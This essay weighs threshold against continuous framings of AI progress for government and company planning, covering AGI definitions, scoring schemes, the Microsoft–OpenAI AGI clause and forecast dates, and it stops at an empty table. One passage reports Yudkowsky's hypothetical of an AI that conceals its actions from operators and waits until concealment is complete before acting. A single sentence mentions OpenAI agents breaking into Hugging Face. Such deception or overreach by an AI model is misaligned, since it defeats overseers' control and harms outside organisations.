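# Thresholds or continuous growth: how to frame AI progress for planning and governance

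## What are the threshold and continuous framings?

Governments, companies and research funders that plan for artificial intelligence (AI) think about its progress in two broad ways. Under a threshold framing, they plan around a milestone, most often the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Under a continuous framing, they treat no single point as decisive and plan around AI's current capabilities, its effect on the economy and how fast both are growing.

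A labour ministry might have to decide when to expand retraining for office workers. Its officials could pick a forecast date for AGI, say 2032, and have new courses ready the year before. The classrooms may then be half empty if AGI comes five years late, and the courses will open too late if AI displaces bookkeepers in 2029 and nobody calls it AGI. The officials could instead fund more places as measured job losses rise. They would not have to guess when AGI will arrive, but colleges need time to hire teachers, so the help would always come somewhat late. They could also combine the two approaches by tracking job losses continuously and agreeing in advance to release a fixed sum once unemployment among clerical workers has stayed above a stated rate for two quarters.

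A few terms make these plans easier to compare. A threshold is a level of some quantity at which the situation, or a rule, changes. A milestone date is the forecast date for crossing a threshold, such as 2032 in the ministry's first plan. A trigger is an observable condition, such as one based on the clerical unemployment rate, that starts an action agreed beforehand. Capability is what an AI system can do in tests. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into everyday use, including the changes in work and organisation that this requires.

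AGI has many definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field for the research organisation RAND, mostly uses the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. The term "transformative AI" instead describes AI by its effect. Sarma and colleagues trace it to Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 defined it as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often quantify this, for example as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. So a system might qualify as AGI in a laboratory without changing the economy, and AI with large gaps in its abilities might still transform the economy.

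### Capability, effects and decisions

People arguing about thresholds often conflate three questions: whether AI's capability grows smoothly, whether its effects on society do, and whether planners should tie their decisions to fixed points.

How AI capability and its effects grow is a factual question, but whether to act at fixed points is a choice about how to run an institution. Fixed points can make sense even when growth is gradual. For example, a town may evacuate when a slowly rising river reaches an agreed mark, even though the water is no different there. The town uses a mark because it can't partly evacuate, and because nobody wants to debate the decision while the water is rising.

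For the questions of fact, Sarma and colleagues offer a useful division into three stages:

- Capability existence is the first time a system with a given ability exists, probably inside the company that developed it.
- Operational deployment is the point at which people have built that ability into widely used products or workflows, before broad social effects appear.
- Societal transformation onset is the point at which AI begins to affect productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics measurably and at a significant scale.

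The RAND study synthesizes other people's forecasting work. Language models drafted most of its prose, and the researchers directed and checked them. Its stages are best used to sort claims, which they do well. For example, Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, since one is forecasting a capability and the other a change in the economy. The fifteen-year gap is what matters most to the ministry, because if it planned for mass redundancy in 2030, it would retrain many people who still had jobs.

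Nobody knows how long the gaps will be. In American manufacturing, productivity rose across the sector two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software can spread much faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues add that sufficiently capable AI might speed up its own deployment. The ChatGPT figure measures access, though, while the electricity figure measures how long it took for productivity to rise across an industry.

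Progress can be abrupt at one stage and gradual at another. Suppose that in February no system comes close to doing a bookkeeper's whole job, and in March a laboratory builds one that can. Capability has jumped, but employment could still change gradually, because each firm has to buy the system, connect it to its accounts, satisfy its auditors and decide who answers for mistakes, and thousands of firms may do this at different speeds.

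Smooth progress can also have abrupt consequences. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, made this point in a published discussion with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He noted that the first nuclear pile to sustain a chain reaction, built by physicists in Chicago, had been almost critical an hour earlier. The physicists had built it up continuously, but the result changed abruptly. He imagined something similar for an AI that aimed to hide its actions from its operators. If it could conceal 95 per cent of what it was doing, it would have reason to wait, but if it could conceal everything, it would have reason to act. The AI case is hypothetical, and neither example helps anyone estimate how likely such a jump is.

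The three questions can also have different answers for different ministries. A security agency has to watch what laboratories can do, because a dangerous ability may matter before anyone has deployed it widely. Labour and education policy, as Sarma and colleagues suggest, can follow observed effects.

### Level, rate and date

If a measure of AI's ability doubles at regular intervals, planners can calculate when it will reach a given level. A measure that starts at 1 reaches 8 after three doublings, which takes three years if it doubles every year and four and a half years if it doubles every 18 months. In general, the time needed to rise from 1 to a level L is the doubling time multiplied by log₂ L, the number of doublings required.

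The level, the rate and the date are therefore three different things to plan around. Suppose the ministry has written "year 3" into its plan and growth turns out to be the slower kind. The measure will then be at 4 in year 3, half of what the officials prepared for. If they had written "when the measure reaches 8", they would have acted at the right moment under either rate, provided they could act at once. Usually they can't, so even a plan built on a level needs some estimate of the rate. If the courses take a year to set up, for example, work has to begin when the measure is at 4 under the faster growth and at about 5 under the slower.

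The same formula shows which disagreements affect the date most. Raising the threshold from 8 to 16 delays the crossing by one doubling time, while making the doubling time 50% longer makes the wait for any threshold 50% longer. Disagreements about exactly how good an AI must be to count as AGI may therefore change the date less than disagreements about the pace, provided that growth is exponential and a single number can represent ability. Neither condition can be safely assumed. AI's capabilities are jagged, meaning above human level in some tasks and far below it in others, and two definitions of AGI may pick out different tasks rather than different levels of the same ability.

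The task horizon is a real measure that behaves like the example. Introduced by the research organisation METR in 2025, it is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Sarma and colleagues report that the horizon at a 50 per cent success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with signs of a faster pace towards the end. They wrote in early 2026 that AI agents could carry out week-long subprojects by the late 2020s if the longer trend held, and perhaps by late 2026 or early 2027 if the faster pace persisted. The two forecasts concern the same level of capability and differ only in the assumed rate of growth.

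### Continuous does not mean slow

Continuous progress can still leave little time to prepare. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, illustrates this with the face of Mount Everest. It is continuous, in that no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away, but you still wouldn't want to ski down it. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted that AI would go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by their economic value, to all of them in about three years.

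"Takeoff" is the field's word for AI's passage from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. By the usual definition, from *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. The four-year doubling has to finish before the one-year doubling starts. Otherwise any growing economy that doubled within one year would meet the condition, because it would also have at least doubled over the four years ending with that year.

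Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. At 3 per cent, the figure Christiano used for ordinary growth, doubling takes about 23 years. His "slow" takeoff therefore includes a period in which the whole world economy grows about six times as fast as usual, followed by even faster growth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries and "fast" for one lasting minutes to days, so two people who agree that takeoff will be slow may have quite different futures in mind.

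Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research project AI Impacts, applied Christiano's test to history. He searched estimates of gross world product for periods in which output doubled without having already doubled over a period at most four times as long. He found two apparent cases around the beginnings of farming, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and another, less certain, between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Output figures for those millennia are sparse and rough, so these cases may not be real. The industrial revolution did not qualify, so it was slow by this definition even though it remade the world.

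A calculation in the online discussion *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows where the boundary between slow and fast takeoff lies. It assumes that AI can substitute perfectly for people, so that its output adds to theirs, and that AI output triples every year. In the year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much, total output rises from 2 to 4, the first one-year doubling. Four years before that year began, AI produced almost nothing, so the total was close to 1. With a little ordinary growth in human output, the economy therefore completes a four-year doubling just before the one-year doubling begins, and the takeoff counts as slow. Yet AI has gone from about a hundredth of human output to three times human output in five years, which would not seem slow to a ministry that needs a year to hire teachers.

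Yudkowsky thought the output test missed his view entirely. He expected growth to stay at around 5 per cent a year until an AI abruptly killed everyone, in which case economic statistics would give no warning. His objection is a reason for planners to keep measures of capability separate from measures of economic effect, whichever they mainly rely on.

### Who holds which position

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject AGI as a milestone. They hold that if a company announced it had built AGI, the news would give businesses and policymakers nothing to act on, because AI's economic effects depend on diffusion, which takes decades. They doubt that self-improving AI will lead to unbounded acceleration, but they want early-warning systems for it in case they are wrong.

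Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, would also drop the word AGI, which she thinks now covers too many different things to be useful. She keeps the idea of a threshold, but argues that anyone who predicts that crossing one will change the world should name the specific milestone and explain why it would have that effect. Her suggestions are fully automated AI research, AI as adaptable as people, AI that no longer needs people for energy or chips, and AI that is conscious or otherwise has moral status. The labour ministry is mostly interested in the adaptability milestone, because Toner links it to massive and irrecoverable job loss.

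The philosopher Toby Ord defends vague thresholds. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), he compares them to a cloud that hikers are climbing towards. The hikers can't say which step takes them into it, but they were right to bring ropes for the poor visibility, and at the summit they all agree that they are above it. Ord concedes that such concepts are most useful when the threshold is far away and least useful near its blurry edge, where he thinks we already are with AGI. For planning, he prefers a threshold of civilisational change, which he puts anywhere from a few years to a century away.

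Others expect a feedback loop, in which AI takes over the research that produces better AI and progress speeds up sharply. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports that some observers see leading companies' current use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, defines a relevant milestone, the Automated Coder, as the point at which a company building AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. Ord accepts that there is a loop but doubts that it will speed up progress so sharply. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he sees thousands of researchers and AI systems working together, with AI taking on coding and simple experiments first, and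 he thinks coding may not be what holds research back.

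## Can anyone tell when AGI has been reached?

A plan that starts when AGI arrives works only if somebody can tell that it has arrived. In a May 2025 essay for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor use the atomic bomb to explain what makes a good milestone. The bomb was observable, because nobody could mistake the explosion, and it had an immediate impact, because it helped to end the Second World War and then reordered world politics. They expect AGI to have neither property, because no level of capability stands out from the levels just below it and new technology spreads too slowly to have an immediate impact. They think people could judge only in retrospect whether a particular system had been AGI.

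The bomb sets a high standard. Economists usually date the start of a recession months after it began, yet governments still prepare for recessions. But they can't easily write a rule that depends on spotting the first day. The two properties therefore matter most when something has to happen the moment AGI arrives, such as a licence expiring or a payment stopping.

### Three ways to define AGI

Narayanan and Kapoor sort definitions of AGI into three kinds: those based on a system's impact on the world, its internal workings, and its behavior in controlled tests.

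OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains the best-known definition of AGI by impact: highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI that did this would change the world greatly, but they call it a category error to look for this property in a laboratory. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether society lets AI run large experiments on people. They think society shouldn't, so even a brilliant system would not do the whole job. Which work is economically valuable also changes, because tasks lose value as AI makes them cheap, and people move to other tasks. A labour ministry that waited for AI to meet this definition would find out from its employment statistics, too late to prepare for the change.

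Other researchers define AGI by whether a system understands cause and effect, plans, and acquires skills as people do. Nobody can observe these internal processes reliably, so researchers use behaviour as a proxy. The most famous example is the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation. But engineers often build systems that pass such tests without the humanlike processes the tests were meant to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI will probably transform a good deal before it resembles a human mind in every respect, so this kind of definition would also be met only after much of that change had happened.

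Most definitions of AGI rely on behaviour, usually performance on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. For example, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus uses exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science to judge "human-machine intelligence parity". A benchmark gives a clear answer, but developers then build systems to do well on it, and those systems may not be much use for other tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a perfected version of o3, an OpenAI model of 2025 that could search the web and use software tools. To play chess, it would download a chess program and run it. It might meet several published definitions of AGI and still be unable to learn a new skill from experience unless its developers retrained it.

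The same machine can count as AGI under one of these kinds of definition but not another. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) took the claim that current AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks, and checked it against five families of definition. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those based on levels of capability, on human psychological tests and on how efficiently a system learns new skills. It could not be judged under the economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones selected the definitions and did all the scoring alone, so another assessor might score the claim differently. Whatever the scores, the definitions measure different things, such as tasks done, labour replaced and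 learning efficiency.

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), worry that people hear the term so often that they assume they agree on its meaning, and so don't discuss what they want AI research to achieve.

### The cloud from far away and from inside

For a long time the differences between definitions of AGI hardly mattered. Toner recalls that researchers coined the term in the early 2000s as a contrast with "narrow" programs that each did one thing, such as recognising postcodes or detecting card fraud. Every version of AGI was far beyond those programs. It also seemed possible that AI would improve evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, and so meet all the definitions at roughly the same time.

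Anyone is unlikely to be able to tell when AGI has been reached, because AI's capabilities are jagged and a system can satisfy one definition long before it satisfies another. Toner points to serious people who declared AGI achieved in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still thought it was a decade or more away. She describes three people who believe they are discussing the same thing, when one means o3 with its tools, another means an AI that could run civilisation without human help, and the third means a machine that works exactly like a human brain, including consciousness. Toner thinks the term had stopped being useful as early as 2022, because ChatGPT was clearly general in a way that earlier programs were not, yet still clearly below human level at most things.

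Ord answers commentators who call terms like AGI useless with an analogy of hikers who rope themselves together for a cloud. He and Toner are closer than this suggests, since she also describes AGI as a fuzzy cloud that was worth pointing to from far away. She thinks AI is now inside it, while Ord writes in his Forethought essay that it is "already getting a bit misty". He mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* that argued the best current systems should count as AGI, but he sets his own bar somewhat higher.

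Much of the planning for AI can go ahead without knowing when AGI has been reached, because the precautions cost little and taking them early does almost no harm. A ministry can train extra teachers, for example, or a regulator can hire people who understand AI. But if one party's right against another ends when AGI is reached, the two have a reason to argue about exactly when that happens.

### Hendrycks's attempt at a score

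One answer to such arguments is to agree on where the threshold lies. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that equals or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the quality of its thinking. It proposes a score from 0 to 100 per cent, with AGI at 100. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, and Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of language models.

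Hendrycks and colleagues adapted their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed the theory over decades using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The adapted list has ten domains, each worth 10 points and divided into narrower skills with sample questions. An assessor tests the system by hand on each skill, using the best tests available at the time rather than a fixed exam, and other people can check whether the grade is reasonable. The score excludes physical skills and specialised professional know-how.

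Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
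| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 gets full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. Users may not notice the gap, because developers work around it, for instance by giving the model a very long text to hold in working memory so that it seems to remember a whole project. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and expect them to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience.

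They also warn against relying on their own total score. A system that scored 90 per cent overall but zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the score for each ability. They list other kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including systems able to engineer a pandemic pathogen or attack power grids. A security agency would care about these systems whatever their total score.

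Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the averaging. An ordinary average lets a strength in one domain make up for a weakness in another, whereas a mind without memory is held back in everything it does. Fourati uses the generalised mean. For n domain scores s₁ to sₙ it is

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores reduce the result more. It becomes the geometric mean as p approaches 0 and the harmonic mean at p = −1. Scores of 90 and 10 in two domains have an ordinary average of 50, a geometric mean of 30 and a harmonic mean of 18. Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1. By this measure, GPT-5 scores 24 per cent and GPT-4 scores 7 per cent.

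Fourati takes some encouragement from GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles designed to resist memorised answers. GPT-5's strongest version scored about 18 per cent, which is closer to 24 than to 57. But percentages on two unrelated scales can be close by chance, and two models are too few to rule that out.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, rejects the equal weights. He argues that speed and memory storage should not count the same, because a slow system can still learn, while one that retains nothing can't build on experience. He suggests basing the weights on how strongly each ability correlates with general intelligence in people and how much the other abilities depend on it. His illustrative weights are 14 per cent for reasoning, 6 per cent for speed and 7 per cent for memory storage. Despite his argument, he gives memory storage less weight than Hendrycks and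 colleagues do. His weights raise GPT-5's total from 57 to about 64 per cent.

So one set of test results can produce a score of 24, 57 or 64. All three rules give 100 to a system with full marks in every domain, so the choice of rule affects only how far a system appears to be from that point. But a government that wanted to act earlier, say at 60 per cent, would have to choose a rule. GPT-5 had already passed that mark by Reynolds's weights, had almost reached it by the equal weights, and was less than halfway there by Fourati's measure.

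Even a perfect score would not convince everyone that a system is AGI. Reynolds also objects to testing a system only once. He imagines a model that scores 70 per cent on reasoning, then 30 per cent on similar problems a day later, and asks which score should count. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) questions whether a theory of human minds can apply to language models at all. *A bad definition of AGI*, a forum post written within a week or so of the proposal, argues less technically that GPT-5 lacks something most people have, though nobody has yet defined it.

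### How Microsoft and OpenAI tried to settle it

Microsoft and OpenAI needed to be able to tell whether OpenAI had achieved AGI, because for years a clause in their partnership would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once it did. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through the companies' public statements.

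In July 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. The phrase divided OpenAI's future work into technology that Microsoft could sell and technology that it couldn't, but gave no way to tell them apart. OpenAI's public definition of AGI was in its Charter, and to apply it, the two companies would have had to agree on whether software was outperforming people across most of the economy.

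OpenAI and Microsoft's 2023 agreement set a financial threshold for AGI, according to documents that the news site The Information described in December 2024. The companies would treat AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, which came to about $100 billion. A sum of money is easier to check than intelligence, and this one protected the investors because their rights would not lapse until the technology could pay them in full. But the reported wording refers to the ability to generate the profits, so the companies could still disagree about whether a system qualified before the money came in. The threshold also has little to do with general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can generate billions too.

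OpenAI (2025) announced a third version in October 2025. OpenAI could still declare that it had achieved AGI, but a panel of independent experts would have to verify the declaration. A good deal depended on their verdict:

- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.
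- Its exclusive right to offer direct access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service would also last until AGI.

This version gave the decision to a panel of experts, but the announcement included no criteria for them to apply, so they would have faced the same rival definitions as everyone else. The companies had also begun to make less depend on the panel's decision. Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran through 2032 whether or not AGI arrived first, and the 2030 limit on its research rights would apply even if the panel never met. In a joint statement in February 2026, the companies confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been reached had not changed.

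Two months later Microsoft and OpenAI dropped the test. Under the terms Microsoft published on 27 April 2026, its licence continues through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison reads those words as the end of the AGI clause, and the news site The Verge reached the same conclusion.

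The companies don't need an expert panel to tell when 2030 ends, and because the dates aren't forecasts, they can't turn out wrong as a predicted arrival date can. But the contract no longer has any link to the technology, so OpenAI will owe the same percentage whether its models stagnate or replace most office workers. The lack of a definition of AGI may not be the only reason the companies abandoned the clause. The amendment also freed OpenAI to sell all its products through other cloud companies and ended Microsoft's own revenue payments to OpenAI, and either change could have been reason enough to renegotiate.

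In the Charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It would work out the details case by case, and it suggested as a typical condition that the rival had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. To keep the promise, someone at OpenAI would have to forecast a competitor's chances, decide that the competitor was trustworthy enough, and then act against the company's commercial interest. The promise still stood when Willison wrote in April 2026, because the Charter's text had not changed since at least March 2019. However, it applies only while no one has built AGI, so it would lapse if OpenAI had already done so.

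### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

Four months after the clause ended, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that the company might have reached AGI. At a press briefing before the launch of its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, he told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He thought people might later see roughly this time, and perhaps this model, as the point when AGI was created. A few days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI, so both men had an interest in the claim.

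When a reporter asked Brockman whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that reaching AGI no longer triggered any contract terms and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report by The New Stack cited in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently dismissed AGI on a podcast as an "irrelevant marketing term". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

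Brockman did boast of one result, on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. The system has to explore each game, work out its rules and aim, and then plan its moves. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports two scores for Astra, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

Both runs used the same model but different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the test. With the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it saved. The other harness used OpenAI-specific features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations, so Astra could reuse earlier work. The test cost $19,000 with this harness and $26,000 with the standard one.

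OpenAI had argued for the second arrangement before Astra came out. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored three times as high when it could retain its reasoning and compress its history. With these settings, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

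Both scores are defensible. The 62.7 per cent score comes from testing every model under the same conditions, which is necessary for comparing rival companies' models, but 99.9 per cent may be the better measure of what OpenAI's technology can do as a whole. A definition of AGI would have to specify whether it applies to a model alone or to a model with the software around it. Reynolds raised much the same problem a year earlier when he asked whether such supports extend a system's abilities or stand in for abilities it lacks.

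ARC Prize drew a limited conclusion. Greg Kamradt of the foundation called Astra "a meaningful step change" in OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*. His colleague Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The foundation will now publish both kinds of score side by side. A journalist at *Fortune* compared archived copies of the launch post and found that five other metrics had changed. Astra's reported hallucination rate, a measure of how often it makes things up, went from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent and back again.

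Other researchers were mostly unconvinced, for different reasons. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a system adapts to new problems, which is only one part of intelligence. He was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected that there was no stable definition by which to judge the claim. She also asked why economic value, which depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, should set the threshold for general intelligence.

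Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Ben Goertzel, who championed AGI when it was unfashionable, found that Astra worked faster than he did but did nothing he couldn't do himself. Goertzel also found that it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another early advocate, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn far more from far less text. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google disagrees with both. He separates generality from level of skill, citing the pocket calculator as a system that is superhuman but narrow. On his view, AGI arrived years before Astra, because the first large language models were already general despite being barely articulate.

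These disagreements have little to do with Astra's test results. The published results are uneven, as Toner would expect. OpenAI reported 97.6 per cent on a set of research-level mathematics problems but 41.4 per cent on a benchmark called AutomationBench, though the two scales are not comparable. AGI Society adds a complication the older definitions did not foresee. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased, more capable model produced it and Astra helped check it, but abilities spread over two systems do not show that either one is general.

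### What the claims changed

The effect on contracts is the easiest to trace. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration by OpenAI would have gone to the expert panel, and if the panel had agreed, the revenue share and Microsoft's rights to research methods would have ended. Under the April 2026 terms, Brockman's remarks changed neither. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about such announcements, although the two companies had removed the consequences four months before he spoke. Brockman might also have chosen his words more carefully if billions of dollars had depended on them.

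Nobody can separate the claims' effect on markets from that of other events in those weeks. Brockman spoke at the launch briefing for Astra, and the Navier–Stokes announcement followed within days. An investor who bought shares in a chipmaker that week may have been responding to the phrase "AGI era", to Astra's abilities or to the Navier–Stokes announcement. To isolate the effect of a declaration, an economist would want one made on a day with no other relevant news, but companies tend to make them at launches.

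Policy has the same problem. OpenAI had just given Astra its highest rating for cyber risk, and officials were still dealing with a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Either gave governments a more concrete reason to act than a remark about an era. Siegler thought on launch day that nothing would change overnight, which is plausible but hard to demonstrate, and that the claim would only feed a growing public backlash against AI.

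A government might respond quite differently if a company made such a claim formally and asked for help. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a RAND exercise that rehearsed this situation, with participants advising the US president. They first read intelligence reports that China's leadership had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had crossed a performance threshold it regarded as AGI, and requested direct government support.

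The participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they took AGI to be. Those who thought it would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, so fast that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures. Participants who worried most about falling behind China favoured speeding up American work or hindering China's, while those who worried most about the technology's safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

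RAND did not assign definitions to participants at random, so the exercise can't show that their definitions caused their recommendations. Someone who already favoured a race with China may have adopted a definition that justified one. Even so, a president who asked these advisers what to do about AGI would have received conflicting answers partly because they defined it differently. Predd and colleagues found that participants wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether a claimed AGI brought a durable advantage, and to judge for itself whether a company's technical claims were true.

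The Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026) describes a policy meeting whose participants found definitions based on benchmarks poorly suited to judging strategic risk. They preferred to ask whether a system could automate a substantial part of research and development, work on its own for long periods or influence the outcome of a military conflict. An official can ask a company each of these questions, and test the answers, without first deciding whether the system is AGI.

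## What does a forecast date for AGI tell a planner?

A forecast date for AGI, such as 2030, usually summarises a forecast distribution, which assigns a probability to each year in which AGI might arrive. The mode is the most likely year. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. An 80 per cent interval runs from the year by which the forecaster gives AGI a 10 per cent chance of having arrived to the year by which that chance reaches 90 per cent.

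A forecast's most likely year, its median and the end of its 80 per cent interval can be far apart, because AGI can't arrive in the past but could take a century. Ord's Forethought essay reproduces Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that can match or beat the best human experts in almost every kind of cognitive work. The most likely year is 2028, but Kokotajlo sees only a 27 per cent chance of such AI by then. His median is 2030, and his 80 per cent interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Kokotajlo is known for expecting AGI soon, yet he sees a one-in-ten chance that it is more than 25 years away.

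Ord's own forecast is later and broader, with a median of 2038 and an 80 per cent interval from 3 to 100 years. He is forecasting AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. AI could meet those two conditions years apart, so even this forecast may combine two dates.

Ord thinks that anyone who hears "four years" will take it to mean about three to five. A policymaker who understood Kokotajlo's whole distribution would conclude that AGI could come any time from next year to six presidential terms from now, with a one-in-five chance that it falls outside that range. Ord admits that this makes the forecast sound less informative than it is, but he still finds it a better summary than "four years".

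Ord wants planners to adopt a similarly broad distribution, whichever forecaster they find most persuasive. Well-informed people from several fields disagree about the date, so adopting a narrow forecast means assuming that most of them are wrong. A specialist with strong evidence might reasonably assume this, but an official in a labour ministry has no good way of telling which specialist is right, so Ord's advice suits the official better than the specialist.

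Forecasters also disagree less than one would think from their medians. In 2023 Kokotajlo and the researchers Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil forecast when AI would be able to replace 99 per cent of current fully remote jobs. Their medians were very different, but their distributions overlapped considerably, and Kokotajlo's forecast has since moved later and Erdil's earlier. Two people may assign the same probabilities even if one warns that AI could transform the world within a few years and the other replies that it will more likely take 10 to 20.

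### How the date moves with the question

In October 2023 Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour.

The survey's date for machines doing every task better than people is hard to reconcile with its date for automating every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better than people ought to be able to do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. That may not account for the gap, because the occupation question was about when automation would be technically possible, according to ViveUSA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?* So a planner should not put much weight on either date alone. Sarma and colleagues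 add that rewording a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

AI Impacts found a similar gap in its next survey, carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the researchers don't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may contribute. They invited almost 20,000 people who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal, and about 10 per cent replied. They think the sample contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less of their research.

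In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how likely it was that most panel members would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed. The median answer was 80 per cent. The institute's published date of 2050 is a median that assumes this happens. Without that assumption, the experts' answers imply roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050, half of the 80 per cent, although medians from different people don't combine exactly.

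Metaculus has an easier question about "weakly general" AI and a harder one about the first general AI system, which also requires robotic skills. The table lists the dates Metaculus forecast in July 2026 alongside the others.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
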